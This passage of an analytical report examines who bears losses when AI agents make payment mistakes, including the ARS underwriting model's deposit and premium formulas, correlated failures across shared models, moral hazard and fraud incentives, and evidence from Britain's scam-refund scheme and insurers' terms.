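The strongest argument for leaving compensation out of AP2 is that it is a separate layer from authorisation. AP2 aims to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish who is liable. A bank, a card network, an insurer and an ARS evaluator could all use the same record while applying different rules about who pays. If AP2 fixed one remedy, that remedy would have to suit both a $5 card purchase and a $50,000 bank transfer in dozens of legal systems, and few companies would adopt AP2.

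That is a good reason to keep the layers apart, but not to build only one of them. Better evidence without new liability rules can make users worse off. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping standard, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business. In a dispute, a merchant with the user's signature on a list that includes block F is in a stronger position than one with only an ordinary online order. The user might have won the same dispute before the mandate existed.

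Wagman doubts that the companies writing the protocols will fix this themselves, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. Wagman proposes settling liability in advance, perhaps by placing it on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The example given is the introduction of chip cards, when the card industry made the party that had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. The industry wrote that rule itself, which suggests that private networks can agree on liability when they want to. A similar rule for agents could make a payment company bear the loss if it failed to check a mandate, and the agent's provider bear it if the agent misread a clear instruction.

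### When settlement becomes deterministic

Hua and colleagues say that the ARS turns the unpredictable performance of an agent into deterministic settlement. In other words, the same inputs always lead to the same payments:

payments = f(agreement, evaluator's ruling, size of the loss)

The software applies this rule without discretion, and Hua and colleagues make clear that the money moves only after an outcome is recorded. But the software does not make the ruling, and the user states the amount of the loss when filing a claim. For a trade, that amount can itself be disputed.

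If an agreement asks for a company's sales "last year" and the provider supplies figures for the financial year that ended in June, one evaluator might pass the report and another might fail it. The settlement would be deterministic either way, but the $50 would go to the provider in the first case and back to the user in the second. If evaluators are right 95% of the time, the system can send the money to the right party at most 95% of the time.

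The narrower guarantee is still useful. Once the evaluator has ruled, a provider can't keep the fee by ignoring e-mails, and the parties can only argue about the ruling. But the software carries out a mistaken ruling just as reliably as a correct one. Under the ARS, the agreement can set a period for disputes. The money should be held until that period ends, even though honest providers would wait longer for their fees.

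*ADRP*'s definitions sensibly distinguish disputes that a program can decide using the signed records from those that need an arbitrator to compare the result with the agreed criteria. Andy's exchange could belong almost entirely to the first group if the agreement required at least 13 Canadian dollars to reach a named account by five o'clock. A program could check this against the bank's record without anyone's opinion, as long as the record was accurate. No program could do the same for a family holiday or a seat "close to the main stage", so an underwriter covering those jobs would have to charge for the risk of mistakes by the evaluator as well as the agent.

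## How large must the deposit and the premium be?

Under the ARS, each underwriter decides what deposit to require from the provider and what premium to charge the user. To test the ARS, Hua and colleagues gave a simulated underwriter a simple pricing model, which shows how the deposit and the premium depend on each other.

### The pricing model

The underwriter starts by estimating the risk. Let p be the true chance that a job fails and loses all the entrusted funds. The underwriter can misjudge p in two ways. The false-negative rate, fn, is the share of failing jobs that it takes for good ones. The false-positive rate, fp, is the share of good jobs that it takes for failing ones. Its estimate, q, is

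q = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp.

If the underwriter makes no errors, q equals p. The estimate then determines s, the deposit as a share of the entrusted funds:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(q − m))).

The constant e is about 2.718. The midpoint, m, is the estimated risk at which the provider must deposit half of the funds, and the steepness, k, controls how quickly the deposit rises around that point. The curve is a sigmoid, or S-shaped, so the deposit is small for safe jobs, close to the full sum for very risky ones, and rises fastest in between.

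If M is the entrusted sum and D the deposit, then

D = sM

premium = q(1 − s)M(1 + L).

After a failure, the deposit covers sM and the underwriter pays (1 − s)M, so the underwriter's expected payout is q(1 − s)M. The loading, L, is an extra charge for running costs, reserves and profit. A loading of 0.2 adds 20%.

### Why the riskier job can have the cheaper premium

Suppose a job involves $1,000, its risk of failure is 5%, and the estimate of that risk is perfect. With a midpoint of 0.20 and a steepness of 20, the deposit share is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.047, because 20 × (0.05 − 0.20) = −3. The provider deposits $47, and the underwriter would have to pay the other $953 after a failure. With a loading of 0.2, the premium is 0.05 × $953 × 1.2, or about $57.

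The other job has a 30% risk. Its deposit share is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.881, so the provider deposits $881 and the underwriter has $119 at stake. The premium is 0.30 × $119 × 1.2, or about $43. The table also includes three risks between those of the two jobs.

| Risk of failure | Deposit | Underwriter's payout after a failure | Premium | Provider's average loss of deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
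| 5% | $47 | $953 | $57 | $2 |
| 10% | $119 | $881 | $106 | $12 |
| 16% | $310 | $690 | $132 | $50 |
| 20% | $500 | $500 | $120 | $100 |
| 30% | $881 | $119 | $43 | $264 |

The premium peaks at a risk of about 16%. Above that, the deposit grows so fast that the underwriter has less to lose on a riskier job. The provider then bears most of the risk, losing an average of $264 on each job with a 30% risk. If it recovered this loss through its fees, protection would cost the user an average of $307 on the 30% job and about $60 on the 5% job, so the riskier job would cost more to protect, as expected. Hua and colleagues' simulated providers do not raise their fees, so a low premium can make a bad provider look cheap to insure.

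A deposit also costs something when nothing goes wrong, because the provider can't use the money elsewhere. At 10% a year, tying up $881 costs 24 cents a day, so a provider charging a $2 fee would lose money on any job longer than about eight days. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of markets for AI agents, assumes that deposits never cost enough to make honest work unprofitable. It leaves the opposite case to future work, but suggests that very large deposits could then defeat their own purpose.

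Deposits can be much larger. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, calculates a deposit of $376,259 for a single high-risk task. Even a reduced deposit of $324,000 would cost the provider about $89 a day. *AgentCity* concludes that only providers with cheap capital could sensibly take such work, unless smaller providers pooled their money.

### Safer jobs go uncovered

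A risk-neutral user cares only about the average result. Without cover, the user's average loss is pM. If the user and the underwriter both know the true risk, the user should buy cover only if

pM > p(1 − s)M(1 + L).

Dividing both sides by pM and rearranging gives

s > L/(1 + L).

Whether a user should buy cover depends on how much of the loss the provider's deposit would meet. With a loading of 0.2, cover is worth buying only if the deposit exceeds one-sixth of the entrusted sum, which it does on the curve above once the risk passes about 12%. A user with the 5% job faces an average loss of $50 and a premium of $57, and does better without cover. A user with the 30% job can avoid an average loss of $300 by paying a $43 premium.

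With a loading of 1.0, cover would be worthwhile only if the deposit exceeded half the sum, so no job with a risk below 20% would qualify. Cover is therefore the best value for the jobs with the largest deposits, which providers are most likely to refuse.

People usually buy insurance even though it costs more than their average loss, because they would rather lose $57 for certain than $1,000 occasionally. For the 5% job, a user would have to be willing to pay at least 14% more than the average loss. Someone exchanging next month's rent might well pay that. A company that makes hundreds of similar exchanges has less reason to, since its losses will tend to average out.

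### A simulated market

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs. The median sum at stake was about $55 and the mean about $112, because a few jobs were much larger than the rest. The risk of failure averaged 15%, though most providers were safer than that and some were far riskier. Every failure resulted in the loss of the whole sum.

The 15% failure rate is an assumption, since nobody knows how often real agents fail. The premium depends heavily on this rate. Under the settings above, the premium on a $1,000 job would be only 12 cents at one failure in 10,000, and about $1.18 at one in 1,000. Running the scheme would probably cost more than either premium.

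The simulated users do not know a provider's true risk, so each estimates it from an imperfect memory of the failure rate over the provider's last 100 jobs. They adjust the expected loss for their attitude to risk and choose cover if the result exceeds the premium. A record of 100 jobs is a poor guide to the true risk. A provider with a 5% risk has a 38% chance of showing six or more failures, enough for a risk-neutral user to pay the $57 premium. If the provider then refuses the deposit, half of the users go ahead without cover and the rest cancel.

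To isolate the effect of the loading, Hua and colleagues gave the underwriter perfect estimates. At zero loading, users chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses were 61% lower than in a market without an underwriter. At a loading of 1.0, which doubles the premium, they chose cover for 12.6% of jobs, and their losses were 24% lower. The underwriter's final balance was −1,412 at zero loading and 3,419 at 0.1. It peaked at 9,431 at a loading of 0.6, because higher premiums also drove users away.

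### What the 61% leaves out

The figure for users' losses excludes the premiums they paid. For the 5% job in the earlier example, cover reduces the user's recorded average loss from $50 to zero, but the user pays $57 for it and is $7 worse off on average.

At zero loading with perfect estimates, the underwriter pays out on average what it collects in premiums. Users as a group therefore gain no money from the underwriter, although cover spares some of them a large loss. Their average costs fall only because providers forfeit deposits and because some jobs are cancelled. A cancelled job can't lose money, but the user doesn't get their currency exchanged, and the simulation doesn't count that as a loss.

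It would be more informative to report users' total costs, including premiums, alongside the number of users who lost more than, say, $500. Readers could then compare what cover costs with how well it protects users from large losses.

### Luck in the underwriter's balance

The balance of −1,412 at zero loading may be due to chance. Hua and colleagues take it as evidence that a premium equal to the expected payout cannot cover unusually large losses, but their formulas give an expected balance of exactly zero. Their distributions of sums and risks imply a standard deviation of very roughly 2,500 for the final balance. The exact figure depends on the midpoint and steepness of the deposit curve, which they do not give for these runs. On that estimate, a balance of −1,412 or worse would occur more than a quarter of the time.

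The rise to 3,419 at a loading of 0.1 also looks too large to come from the loading alone. Adding 10% to the premiums should have brought in perhaps 2,000 or 3,000, but the balance improved by 4,831. Hua and colleagues used one fixed random seed, the number that determines all the simulation's random draws. Repeating each setting with a few hundred seeds would take little computation and would show how much of the pattern is noise.

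They are still right that an underwriter needs a positive loading. If its premiums only cover the average cost of claims, it has no money to pay staff, and a bad enough run of claims will use up its funds.

### When the underwriter misjudges the risk

The balance was −67,483 in the run where the underwriter missed every risk and charged nothing, which is close to a simple estimate. With 5,000 jobs averaging $112 and a 15% failure rate, total losses would be about $84,000. Users chose the free cover 82% of the time, so the covered losses would be about $69,000.

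False alarms are less dangerous to the underwriter, but they can make cover far too expensive for good providers' customers. Suppose both error rates are 10%. For the 5% job, the estimate becomes

q = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14.

If the underwriter is right nine times out of ten, the safer job's deposit rises from $47 to $231 and its premium from $57 to $129, although the underwriter's average payout is only $38. For the riskier 30% job, the estimate rises only to 34%, and the premium falls from $43 to $23 because the deposit is now $943. The problem grows as agents improve. If only one job in 10,000 fails, a false-positive rate of 1% makes the estimated risk about a hundred times too high.

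Hua and colleagues contradict themselves about how many failures the underwriter prevents. They say it reduces failures by at most about 19%, when its estimates are accurate, but they also report reductions of 40% to 42% when it often raises false alarms. The rules of the simulation suggest that the larger figure is correct. If the underwriter expects every job to fail, it asks for a deposit equal to the whole sum and charges almost no premium, so nearly every user wants cover. Providers refuse to post 90% of these deposits, and half of the affected users then cancel, so about 45% of jobs never happen. This would prevent about 45% of failures and the same share of successes.

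The same reasoning explains the reduction in users' losses, which Hua and colleagues put at about 53% when false alarms are common. Of every 100 jobs, users would cancel 45, go ahead with 45 without cover and have cover for ten. Their losses would therefore fall by about 55%, mostly because of the cancellations. Hua and colleagues count prevented failures as a benefit to the whole market, but cancelling good and bad jobs alike makes the market smaller without making it safer. The reduction is smaller when estimates are accurate, but it is more encouraging because the deposits then mainly discourage the riskier jobs.

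### Choosing the deposit curve

Hua and colleagues also varied the curve's midpoint from 0.10 to 0.35 and its steepness from 5 to 50. The table gives the extremes, with the midpoint and steepness in brackets where the paper reports them.

| Result | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs for which users chose cover | 30.1% (0.15, 5) | 10.6% (0.35, 50) |
| Reduction in users' losses | 44% (0.20, 10) | 16% |
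| Reduction in failures | 31% (0.10, 5) | 7% (0.35, 50) |
| Underwriter's final balance | 11,166 (0.35, 5) | 1,405 (0.10, 50) |

The lowest use of cover in the paper's results does not fit its explanation that large deposits discourage use by burdening providers. In that result, with a midpoint of 0.35 and a steepness of 50, a provider with a 15% risk would deposit only about five cents on a $1,000 job. The premium then has to cover almost the whole expected loss plus the loading, which makes cover a bad deal for a risk-neutral user. At the settings with the highest use of cover, the same provider would deposit $500, and the premium would be half what it was with the five-cent deposit. Over this range, larger deposits seem to have attracted more users than they put off.

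No curve was best on every measure. An underwriter that cared only about its own balance would choose a midpoint of 0.35 and a steepness of 5, but users' losses fell most with a midpoint of 0.20 and a steepness of 10. Whoever runs a marketplace for agents may therefore want some say in which curve is used.

### One fault, a thousand claims

In the simulation, one job's failure has no effect on any other. Real agents often share a model, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. A faulty update could make many agents fail together.

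Suppose an underwriter covers a batch of 1,000 jobs like the $1,000 job with a 5% risk. It collects about $57,000 in premiums, and on average 50 jobs fail and cost it $47,600. Now suppose that a shared fault makes every job fail in one batch out of 50, and that each job in the other 49 has an independent 3.06% risk. The overall risk per job is still 5%, so the pricing model gives the same premium.

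| | Independent failures | Shared fault in one batch in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per batch | 50 | 50 |
| Underwriter's usual gain per batch | About $9,500 | About $28,000 |
| Reserve, besides premiums, to pay all claims in 99 batches out of 100 | About $7,000 | About $895,000 |

The underwriter with the shared fault looks more profitable most of the time, because the fault rarely appears but accounts for 20 of the 50 failures expected on average. But it needs a reserve more than a hundred times larger. The next batch could easily ruin an underwriter that set its reserve from a few dozen good ones.

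Covering more jobs does not solve the problem. Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026), in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, studied deposits that back services on blockchains. For jobs of equal size and risk, their formula for the variance of losses gives

standard deviation of the average payout per job = v × √(p(1 − p)) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N),

where v is the payout on a failed job, N is the number of jobs, and ρ is the correlation between failures. The correlation is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if all the jobs succeed or fail together. In the example with the shared fault, it is about 0.39.

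With independent failures, the standard deviation is $6.57 per job for 1,000 jobs and $0.66 for 100,000. With the shared fault, it is $129 in both cases, because a larger N shrinks only the second term under the last square root.

The formula assumes that each deposit backs one job, as it does under the ARS. If a provider could pledge the same $881 for three of the 30% jobs and all three failed, the underwriter would hold about $1,760 less in deposits than it had counted on. In Zhang and colleagues' most correlated stress test, letting participants reuse deposits multiplied their rewards by 2.47 and the average of the worst 1% of losses by 3.77.

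### How alike are the agents?

An underwriter could reduce its reserve by spreading its jobs across several models. If it split the 1,000 jobs equally among four models, each with an independent one-in-50 chance of a fault, the reserve would fall from $895,000 to about $210,000. The saving would be smaller if the models tended to fail together.

The evidence on whether different models err independently is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong. They agree more if they share a developer, and also if both are accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models respond to 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value, then compared the remainders. Averaging the remainders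 over any number of models could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model. More capable models behaved more alike. Sharing a provider made no clear difference, though the study had only 21 pairs of models to compare.

Neither study supplies the correlation an underwriter needs, because agents that give similar answers do not necessarily cause losses at the same time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) takes the most cautious view. It puts the correlation between failures of agents on one base model near 1 and allows no reduction in reserves, however many agents there are. The underwriter in the example would then need enough to pay all 1,000 claims. This assumption is reasonable for a faulty update, or for thousands of nearly identical jobs. It seems too strict for ordinary mistakes, since a model that misreads one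 oddly formatted invoice may pay the next 50 correctly.

Trout and colleagues point out that AI companies run several families of models and that most developers keep a backup from another company. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but it helps less when the model keeps working and sends money to the wrong accounts, because nobody switches to the backup until somebody notices the errors.

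### Charging for the worst case

The insurance broker Lockton has warned that agents' transactions could call for different underwriting and pricing, according to Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*. Several proposals add a charge for extreme losses, which the ARS model leaves to the loading. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use

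premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases,

where θ is an ordinary loading and λ sets the charge for extreme losses. For the 5% job, the worst 5% of cases are simply the failures, which cost the underwriter $953 each. With θ at 0.2 and λ at 0.3, the premium rises from $57 to $343. With λ at 1.0 it is $1,010, more than the user has at stake.

That example is extreme because every failure causes a total loss, but it shows why charging for the worst case drives customers away. In Xu and colleagues' simulated insurance market, setting λ at 1.0 raised the rate at which premiums alone covered claims and administration from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. Setting λ at 0.3 raised the rate only from 1.7% to 23.8%. A real insurer could also pay claims from its own capital or from reinsurance (insurance for insurers).

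Another approach is to charge users for the cost of holding the reserve. If investors want 10% a year on the $895,000 and each batch lasts a week, the cost is about $1.72 per job. If the jobs last a year, it is about $90, more than the original premium. So cover for a currency exchange that takes minutes need not be expensive, even with the risk of a shared fault, as long as the underwriter limits how many jobs are open at once. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) applies a similar limit to individual actions. It prices each action before the agent takes it and deducts the price from a fixed reserve.

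Xu and colleagues and Trout and colleagues both want prices to depend on more than the model. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, charging one price per product produced an average pricing error of $17,700 per job. Basing the price on the customer, the task and a record of the agent's actions reduced the error to $569. Xu and colleagues calculated the losses from rules they had written, so the figures show that the extra information matters but don't show how much a real insurer would save. They also restrict the method to agents with a defined role and limited permissions, because the history of an agent that can do anything is a poor guide to its next job.

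To calculate a premium, Trout and colleagues multiply the severity, probability and amount of exposure by factors for the system's design, the industry and the risk of simultaneous claims. They then divide by one minus the profit margin to allow for profit. Until claims data exist, they would estimate the probability by testing the agent, and repeat the tests as the agent changes. This is better than waiting years for claims from models that nobody uses any more, although the rate in tests can be far from the real one.

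The factor for simultaneous claims is the hardest to set. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price a failure at an AI company that affects many customers. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently deal with this by setting low limits and excluding some failures of AI companies' models. In the example of the 1,000 jobs, excluding the shared fault would cut the reserve from $895,000 to a few thousand dollars. It would also remove 40% of the expected claims, so the premium should fall by the same proportion. Users would still be covered for isolated mistakes, but none would be repaid in the one batch in 50 when they all lost their money.

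## Do deposits and reimbursement make providers and users more careful?

The pricing model for the ARS treats each job's risk of failure as fixed, but a provider can lower that risk by checking payments before they go out, and a user can lower it by giving clearer instructions. Whether they do so depends partly on who pays when something goes wrong.

### When a deposit makes checking worthwhile

Suppose an agent pays $1,000 invoices and loses the whole sum in 5% of jobs. For $20 a job, the provider can have a second model compare the payee and amount with the instruction, and have a person look at any mismatch. This cuts the risk to 1%. The checks prevent an average of $40 in losses per job, which is more than they cost. The table shows the provider's average cost per job, leaving out its fee and assuming that it buys any insurance itself at a premium equal to the expected loss.

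| Who bears the loss | Cost without checks | Cost with checks | Cheaper for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | $0 | $20 | No checks |
| Provider up to a $100 deposit, user the rest | $5 | $21 | No checks |
| Provider up to a $600 deposit, user the rest | $30 | $26 | Checks |
| Insurer, same premium either way | $50 | $70 | No checks |
| Insurer, lower premium with checks | $50 | $30 | Checks |

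A deposit makes the provider check only if

amount at stake > cost of checks ÷ reduction in the risk of failure.

Here the threshold is $20 ÷ 0.04, or $500. A fee held in escrow counts towards it, so a provider charging $40 would need a deposit of just over $460. On a $300 job, even a deposit of the full amount would not make the provider check, but the checks would not be worthwhile because they would cost $20 and prevent only $12 of losses on average.

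Full insurance removes the provider's reason to check, unless the insurer can see whether the provider is checking. Under the ARS, the user buys the insurance, so the premium affects the provider only indirectly, by making its service more expensive. The provider's direct reasons to be careful are the fee and the deposit.

### Providers too poor to be careful

A user could also sue a provider that lost $1,000, but the threat does little to deter a provider that has only $100. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm with $30,000 treats an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes it liable for $30,000. It therefore takes too little care, and it may also take on work it should refuse. A provider with $100 would accept the unchecked invoice job for a profit of $15 because its own expected loss is only $5, even though the total expected loss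 is $50.

Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance. If the firm with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium would go towards liability it couldn't have paid anyway. Shavell found that requiring such a firm by law to insure leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe care and link premiums to it. If they can't, a firm with compulsory full cover takes no care at all.

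Shavell's victims are strangers who can't influence the risk, whereas users choose their providers. A user who knew about the checks should be willing to pay up to $40 extra for them, which would solve the problem without any deposit. But users usually can't see what a provider does before it sends a payment. A provider can promise checks and then skip them, and a deposit makes the promise more believable.

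A smaller deposit would be enough if the provider got it back after any failure in which it had carried out the agreed checks. Skipping the checks would then cost the provider 5% of the deposit on average, and doing them would cost $20, so any deposit above $400 would make the checks worthwhile. Shavell makes the same point about negligence rules, under which a careful firm owes nothing. However, somebody would have to verify that the checks were done, and the user or the underwriter would bear the whole loss in the 1% of jobs that failed despite the checks.

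### Users who stop paying attention

Users can prevent some failures too. Suppose reading the confirmation screen takes a dollar's worth of a user's time and lowers the risk of losing $1,000 by half a percentage point. Reading it prevents $5 of losses on average, but a user who would be fully reimbursed saves nothing and may click through without reading. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else pays for the loss.

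The usual remedy is an excess, the first part of a loss that the user bears. By the same formula as for the provider, the excess has to be more than $200 to make reading worthwhile. That would leave users without cover for most everyday mistakes, including Fowler's $31 eggs. In the ARS simulation the median sum at stake was about $55, so a $200 excess would exclude more than half of the jobs from cover. Making the user bear 20% of every loss would preserve some cover for small jobs, but the user would have to pay $2,000 when a $10,000 exchange goes wrong.

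A coverage limit discourages users from entrusting too much money to an agent. If the limit is $1,000, a user who hands over $10,000 could lose $9,000. But the limit also leaves people without full cover for the losses they can least afford.

Earlier legal scholarship on payments supports giving the user a small, fixed share of losses. In 1987 the law professors Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin proposed dividing payment losses by three principles: loss spreading (put the loss on whoever can spread it over many customers), loss reduction (put it on whoever can prevent it) and loss imposition (use rules that are cheap to apply). They concluded, as quoted in Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses*, that the bank should bear a loss if only it can reduce that loss, but that both sides should share the loss if both can reduce it, with "a relatively low limit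 on the consumer portion". Neither side should be able to shift its share by proving the other careless, because arguing about blame also costs money. Levitin (2011), in *Private Disordering*, also defends the American caps on cardholders' liability.

For the $1,000 invoice, the user would then bear perhaps $50 and the provider the rest. An excess of $50 wouldn't justify the dollar spent reading the screen, but users have other reasons to avoid a loss. Facciolo cites the law professor Ronald Mann's suggestion that the hassle of reversing a payment, and doubt about getting the money back, may keep people careful enough. Still, there are limits to how careful users can be expected to be, since people who don't read their bank statements are unlikely to read an agent's log. Facciolo repeats a blog comment by someone who found that a pornography website had taken $75 a month from his parents'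 account for five years without either of them noticing.

### Staged losses

Cover also lets dishonest users make false claims. Suppose a user and a provider collude on a $1,000 job with an estimated risk of 5%, for which the ARS pricing example gave a deposit of $47 and a premium of $57. The agent sends the money, supposedly by mistake, to an account that the pair control, and the user claims for the loss. The pair keep the original $1,000 and receive another $1,000, so after losing the deposit and the premium they gain $896. On the job with a 30% risk, where the deposit was $881 and the premium $43, they would gain only $76. Collusion is therefore most profitable with the providers that look safest, because their deposits are smallest.

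A dishonest user could also trick an honest provider's agent into making the transfer, and the provider would then lose its deposit too. A coverage limit reduces what such users can gain. Investigating the recipient's account may expose them, but it makes honest users wait longer for their money. An excess deters them less, because a user who steals $1,000 still keeps $950 after a $50 excess.

### A good record, then a large theft

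A provider can also earn trust honestly on small jobs and then run off with the money from a big one. Suppose that its good record has brought its deposit down to 4.7% of the entrusted sum, and that its future business is worth $3,000 in profit. If it takes the money from a $10,000 job, it loses a deposit of $470 and the $3,000, and ends up $6,530 ahead. Honesty pays only if

deposit + value of future business > sum the provider could take.

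The deposit would have to be more than $7,000. Users in the ARS simulation go by the failure rate over the last 100 jobs, which gives no warning because it counts a $5 job the same as a $5,000 one.

A marketplace could weight a provider's record by the size of its jobs, or cap each job at twice the size of the largest one completed so far. Under that cap, an honest newcomer starting with a $50 job would need at least eight successful jobs before it could take on one worth $10,000. A thief would need the same number, but could get through them faster by hiring its own agent through fake accounts. Reputation works better when a provider can't easily return under another name. If the provider is an identifiable company, its owners also risk prosecution, which Shavell suggests as a deterrent for firms with too few assets to fear a lawsuit.

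### What large deposits do to small firms

The surest protection against theft is a deposit as large as the entrusted sum, but it would halve the business many small providers could do with a deposit of half that sum. A firm with $5,000 of capital can handle ten $1,000 jobs at a time if each needs a $500 deposit, but only five if each needs $1,000. A firm with $800 couldn't cover the $1,000 deposit for a single job.

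Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analysed the trade-off in requiring people to hold a minimum level of assets before they take part in an activity that can harm others. The rule keeps out the people with the weakest reasons to be careful, but also some whose work is worth more than the harm they can be expected to cause. In Shavell's model, the best minimum is always below the full harm, because someone who can pay for almost all of it is already nearly as careful as they should be, and excluding them gains little.

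The model covers carelessness, but providers can also steal. For the invoice job, a deposit of just over $500 is enough to make the provider check, but not to stop it from keeping the $1,000. It would make sense to require a deposit of the full $1,000 from an anonymous provider with a cryptocurrency wallet, and about half that from a registered company that the user can find and sue. A small firm could offer a surety company's guarantee instead of its own cash, but it would have to pay a fee, and a new firm without a record might not get the guarantee.

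### Britain's refunds for scam victims

The best evidence on whether reimbursement changes behaviour comes from a British scheme for authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most consumers who fall for one. The main terms are:

- a maximum of £85,000 per claim
- an optional excess of up to £100, which firms can't apply to customers whose vulnerability contributed to the loss
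- an equal split of the refund between the firm that sent the money and the firm that received it
- no refund for customers who ignored the required standard of caution, again with an exception for vulnerable people
- no cover for international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or disputes about the quality of goods

The newest figures from the Payment Systems Regulator, PSR (2026), cover the first 18 months, to the end of March 2026. Victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible scams. Firms settled 82% of claims within five business days. They rejected 3% for the victim's lack of caution, and 2% in the latest quarter.

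The equal split gave receiving firms a new reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use, because most had previously paid nothing. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, between 2023 and the scheme's first year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. One firm said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its controls, after which it introduced new screening models, payment holds and clearer warnings.

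The scheme applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Firms with unusually bad figures also tend to improve by chance. But figures fell by more than half at each of the five worst firms, which seems too much for chance alone, and the firms' own accounts of why they invested also suggest another cause.

Some of the fraud seems to have moved to international scams, which the scheme doesn't cover. Losses from these rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Firms also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. If the scheme caused the whole rise in international scams, and if scams that victims have yet to report fell as much as the others, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Critics quoted in Payment Expert's *UK’s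 APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (2026) say the rules don't stop scams. The fall in fraud makes that hard to accept, but their objection to the expense is stronger.

Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the scheme existed, and it couldn't have made the rest less careful. The low rejection rate doesn't show that customers stayed careful either, because firms said they found the caution standard hard to apply even to customers they considered careless. In a survey of over 1,500 adults described in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, refunded victims said they felt more vigilant, but the fraud itself may have caused this.

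Like the British firms, providers of AI agents can install checks that their customers can't, so making them pay for failures should have a similar effect. The equal split would work less well for agents, because a receiving bank can spot an account that collects money from dozens of scam victims but can't know that an agent meant to pay somebody else. Moral hazard could also be a bigger problem with agents than it has been in Britain, because people who pay a premium for cover know that they are covered.

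### How many claims are false?

British firms rejected 0.5% of scam claims by value because they had established that the customer was lying. The true share of false claims is probably higher, as some firms suspect more than they can prove.

The problem is older in card payments, where a cardholder can keep a purchase and tell the bank that it never came. Many of the figures come from companies that sell tools for fighting disputes. Datos Insights' *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (2025), which Visa's merchant services business distributes, puts such claims at 21% of chargebacks for one group of merchants. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City studied chargebacks independently in 2016, using data from payment processors. They found that the figures varied by type of merchant and that their fraud results broadly matched other fraud statistics. But chargeback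 data record the reason the cardholder gave, whether or not it was true, so they can show how common disputes are but not how many cardholders lied.

Even if 21% of all Visa disputes were false, false disputes would affect fewer than one payment in 9,500. A card network can tolerate that rate, but it could be serious for an underwriter of reliable agents. If agents lose the money in one of every 10,000 payments and users make false claims about another, half of all claims are false and the premium has to double. False claims also matter more as agents improve, because only the honest claims become rarer.

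### American Express's terms

American Express appears to be the only large card issuer to have published terms for covering an agent's mistakes. The protection it promised in April 2026 applies to US credit cards that it issues itself. Its published summary of the terms gave no start date, maximum payout or deadline for claims.

A cardholder could claim when a purchase differs from the intent they confirmed and the agent sent to American Express. They must first try to return the goods, if possible. The company would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error. It may refuse claims that are fraudulent or in which the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples of such wording.

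An agent that buys tickets for row 30 when the recorded intent was rows 1 to 10 should therefore qualify, while a seat that isn't "close to the main stage" probably would not. If the agent misread the request and the cardholder confirmed the misreading, the purchase matches the recorded intent and the cardholder has no claim. These terms give users a good reason to write precise instructions and to read what they confirm. They give providers less reason to be careful, because the summary describes no requirement for providers to repay American Express. But American Express can limit purchases by agents, so a provider whose agent kept making mistakes would risk losing access to the company's cards.

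The promise was also fairly cheap to make. When American Express announced it, few people were using agents to shop, according to Fortune (2026).

### Business insurance

Armilla, which insures AI risks with backing from the Lloyd's of London market, offers businesses a separate AI liability policy that includes autonomous agents, with limits of up to $25 million per organisation, according to FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M*. A liability policy normally pays what the insured business owes to others. It could help a provider compensate its users, but a household whose own agent paid the wrong person couldn't claim on it directly.

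Ordinary business insurance policies are becoming less useful for these losses. They used to cover many AI risks simply because they didn't exclude them. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are now adding exclusions and narrower definitions to cyber, technology, directors' and employment policies, often through small wording changes that a customer could miss. In April 2026, Hopkins discussed an absolute exclusion for AI risks with the people who draft policies for the Lloyd's market (*AI and Policy Wordings*, 2026).

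Other insurers still cover AI losses but cap the amount. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, a business with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 of it for AI claims, so if its agent lost $2 million, the insurer would pay a quarter. QBE and Beazley are among the insurers introducing such caps, though the early examples concern stolen access to AI systems and regulatory fines, not misdirected payments. The insurance broker Assured (2026) thinks press reports have overstated the importance of these caps.

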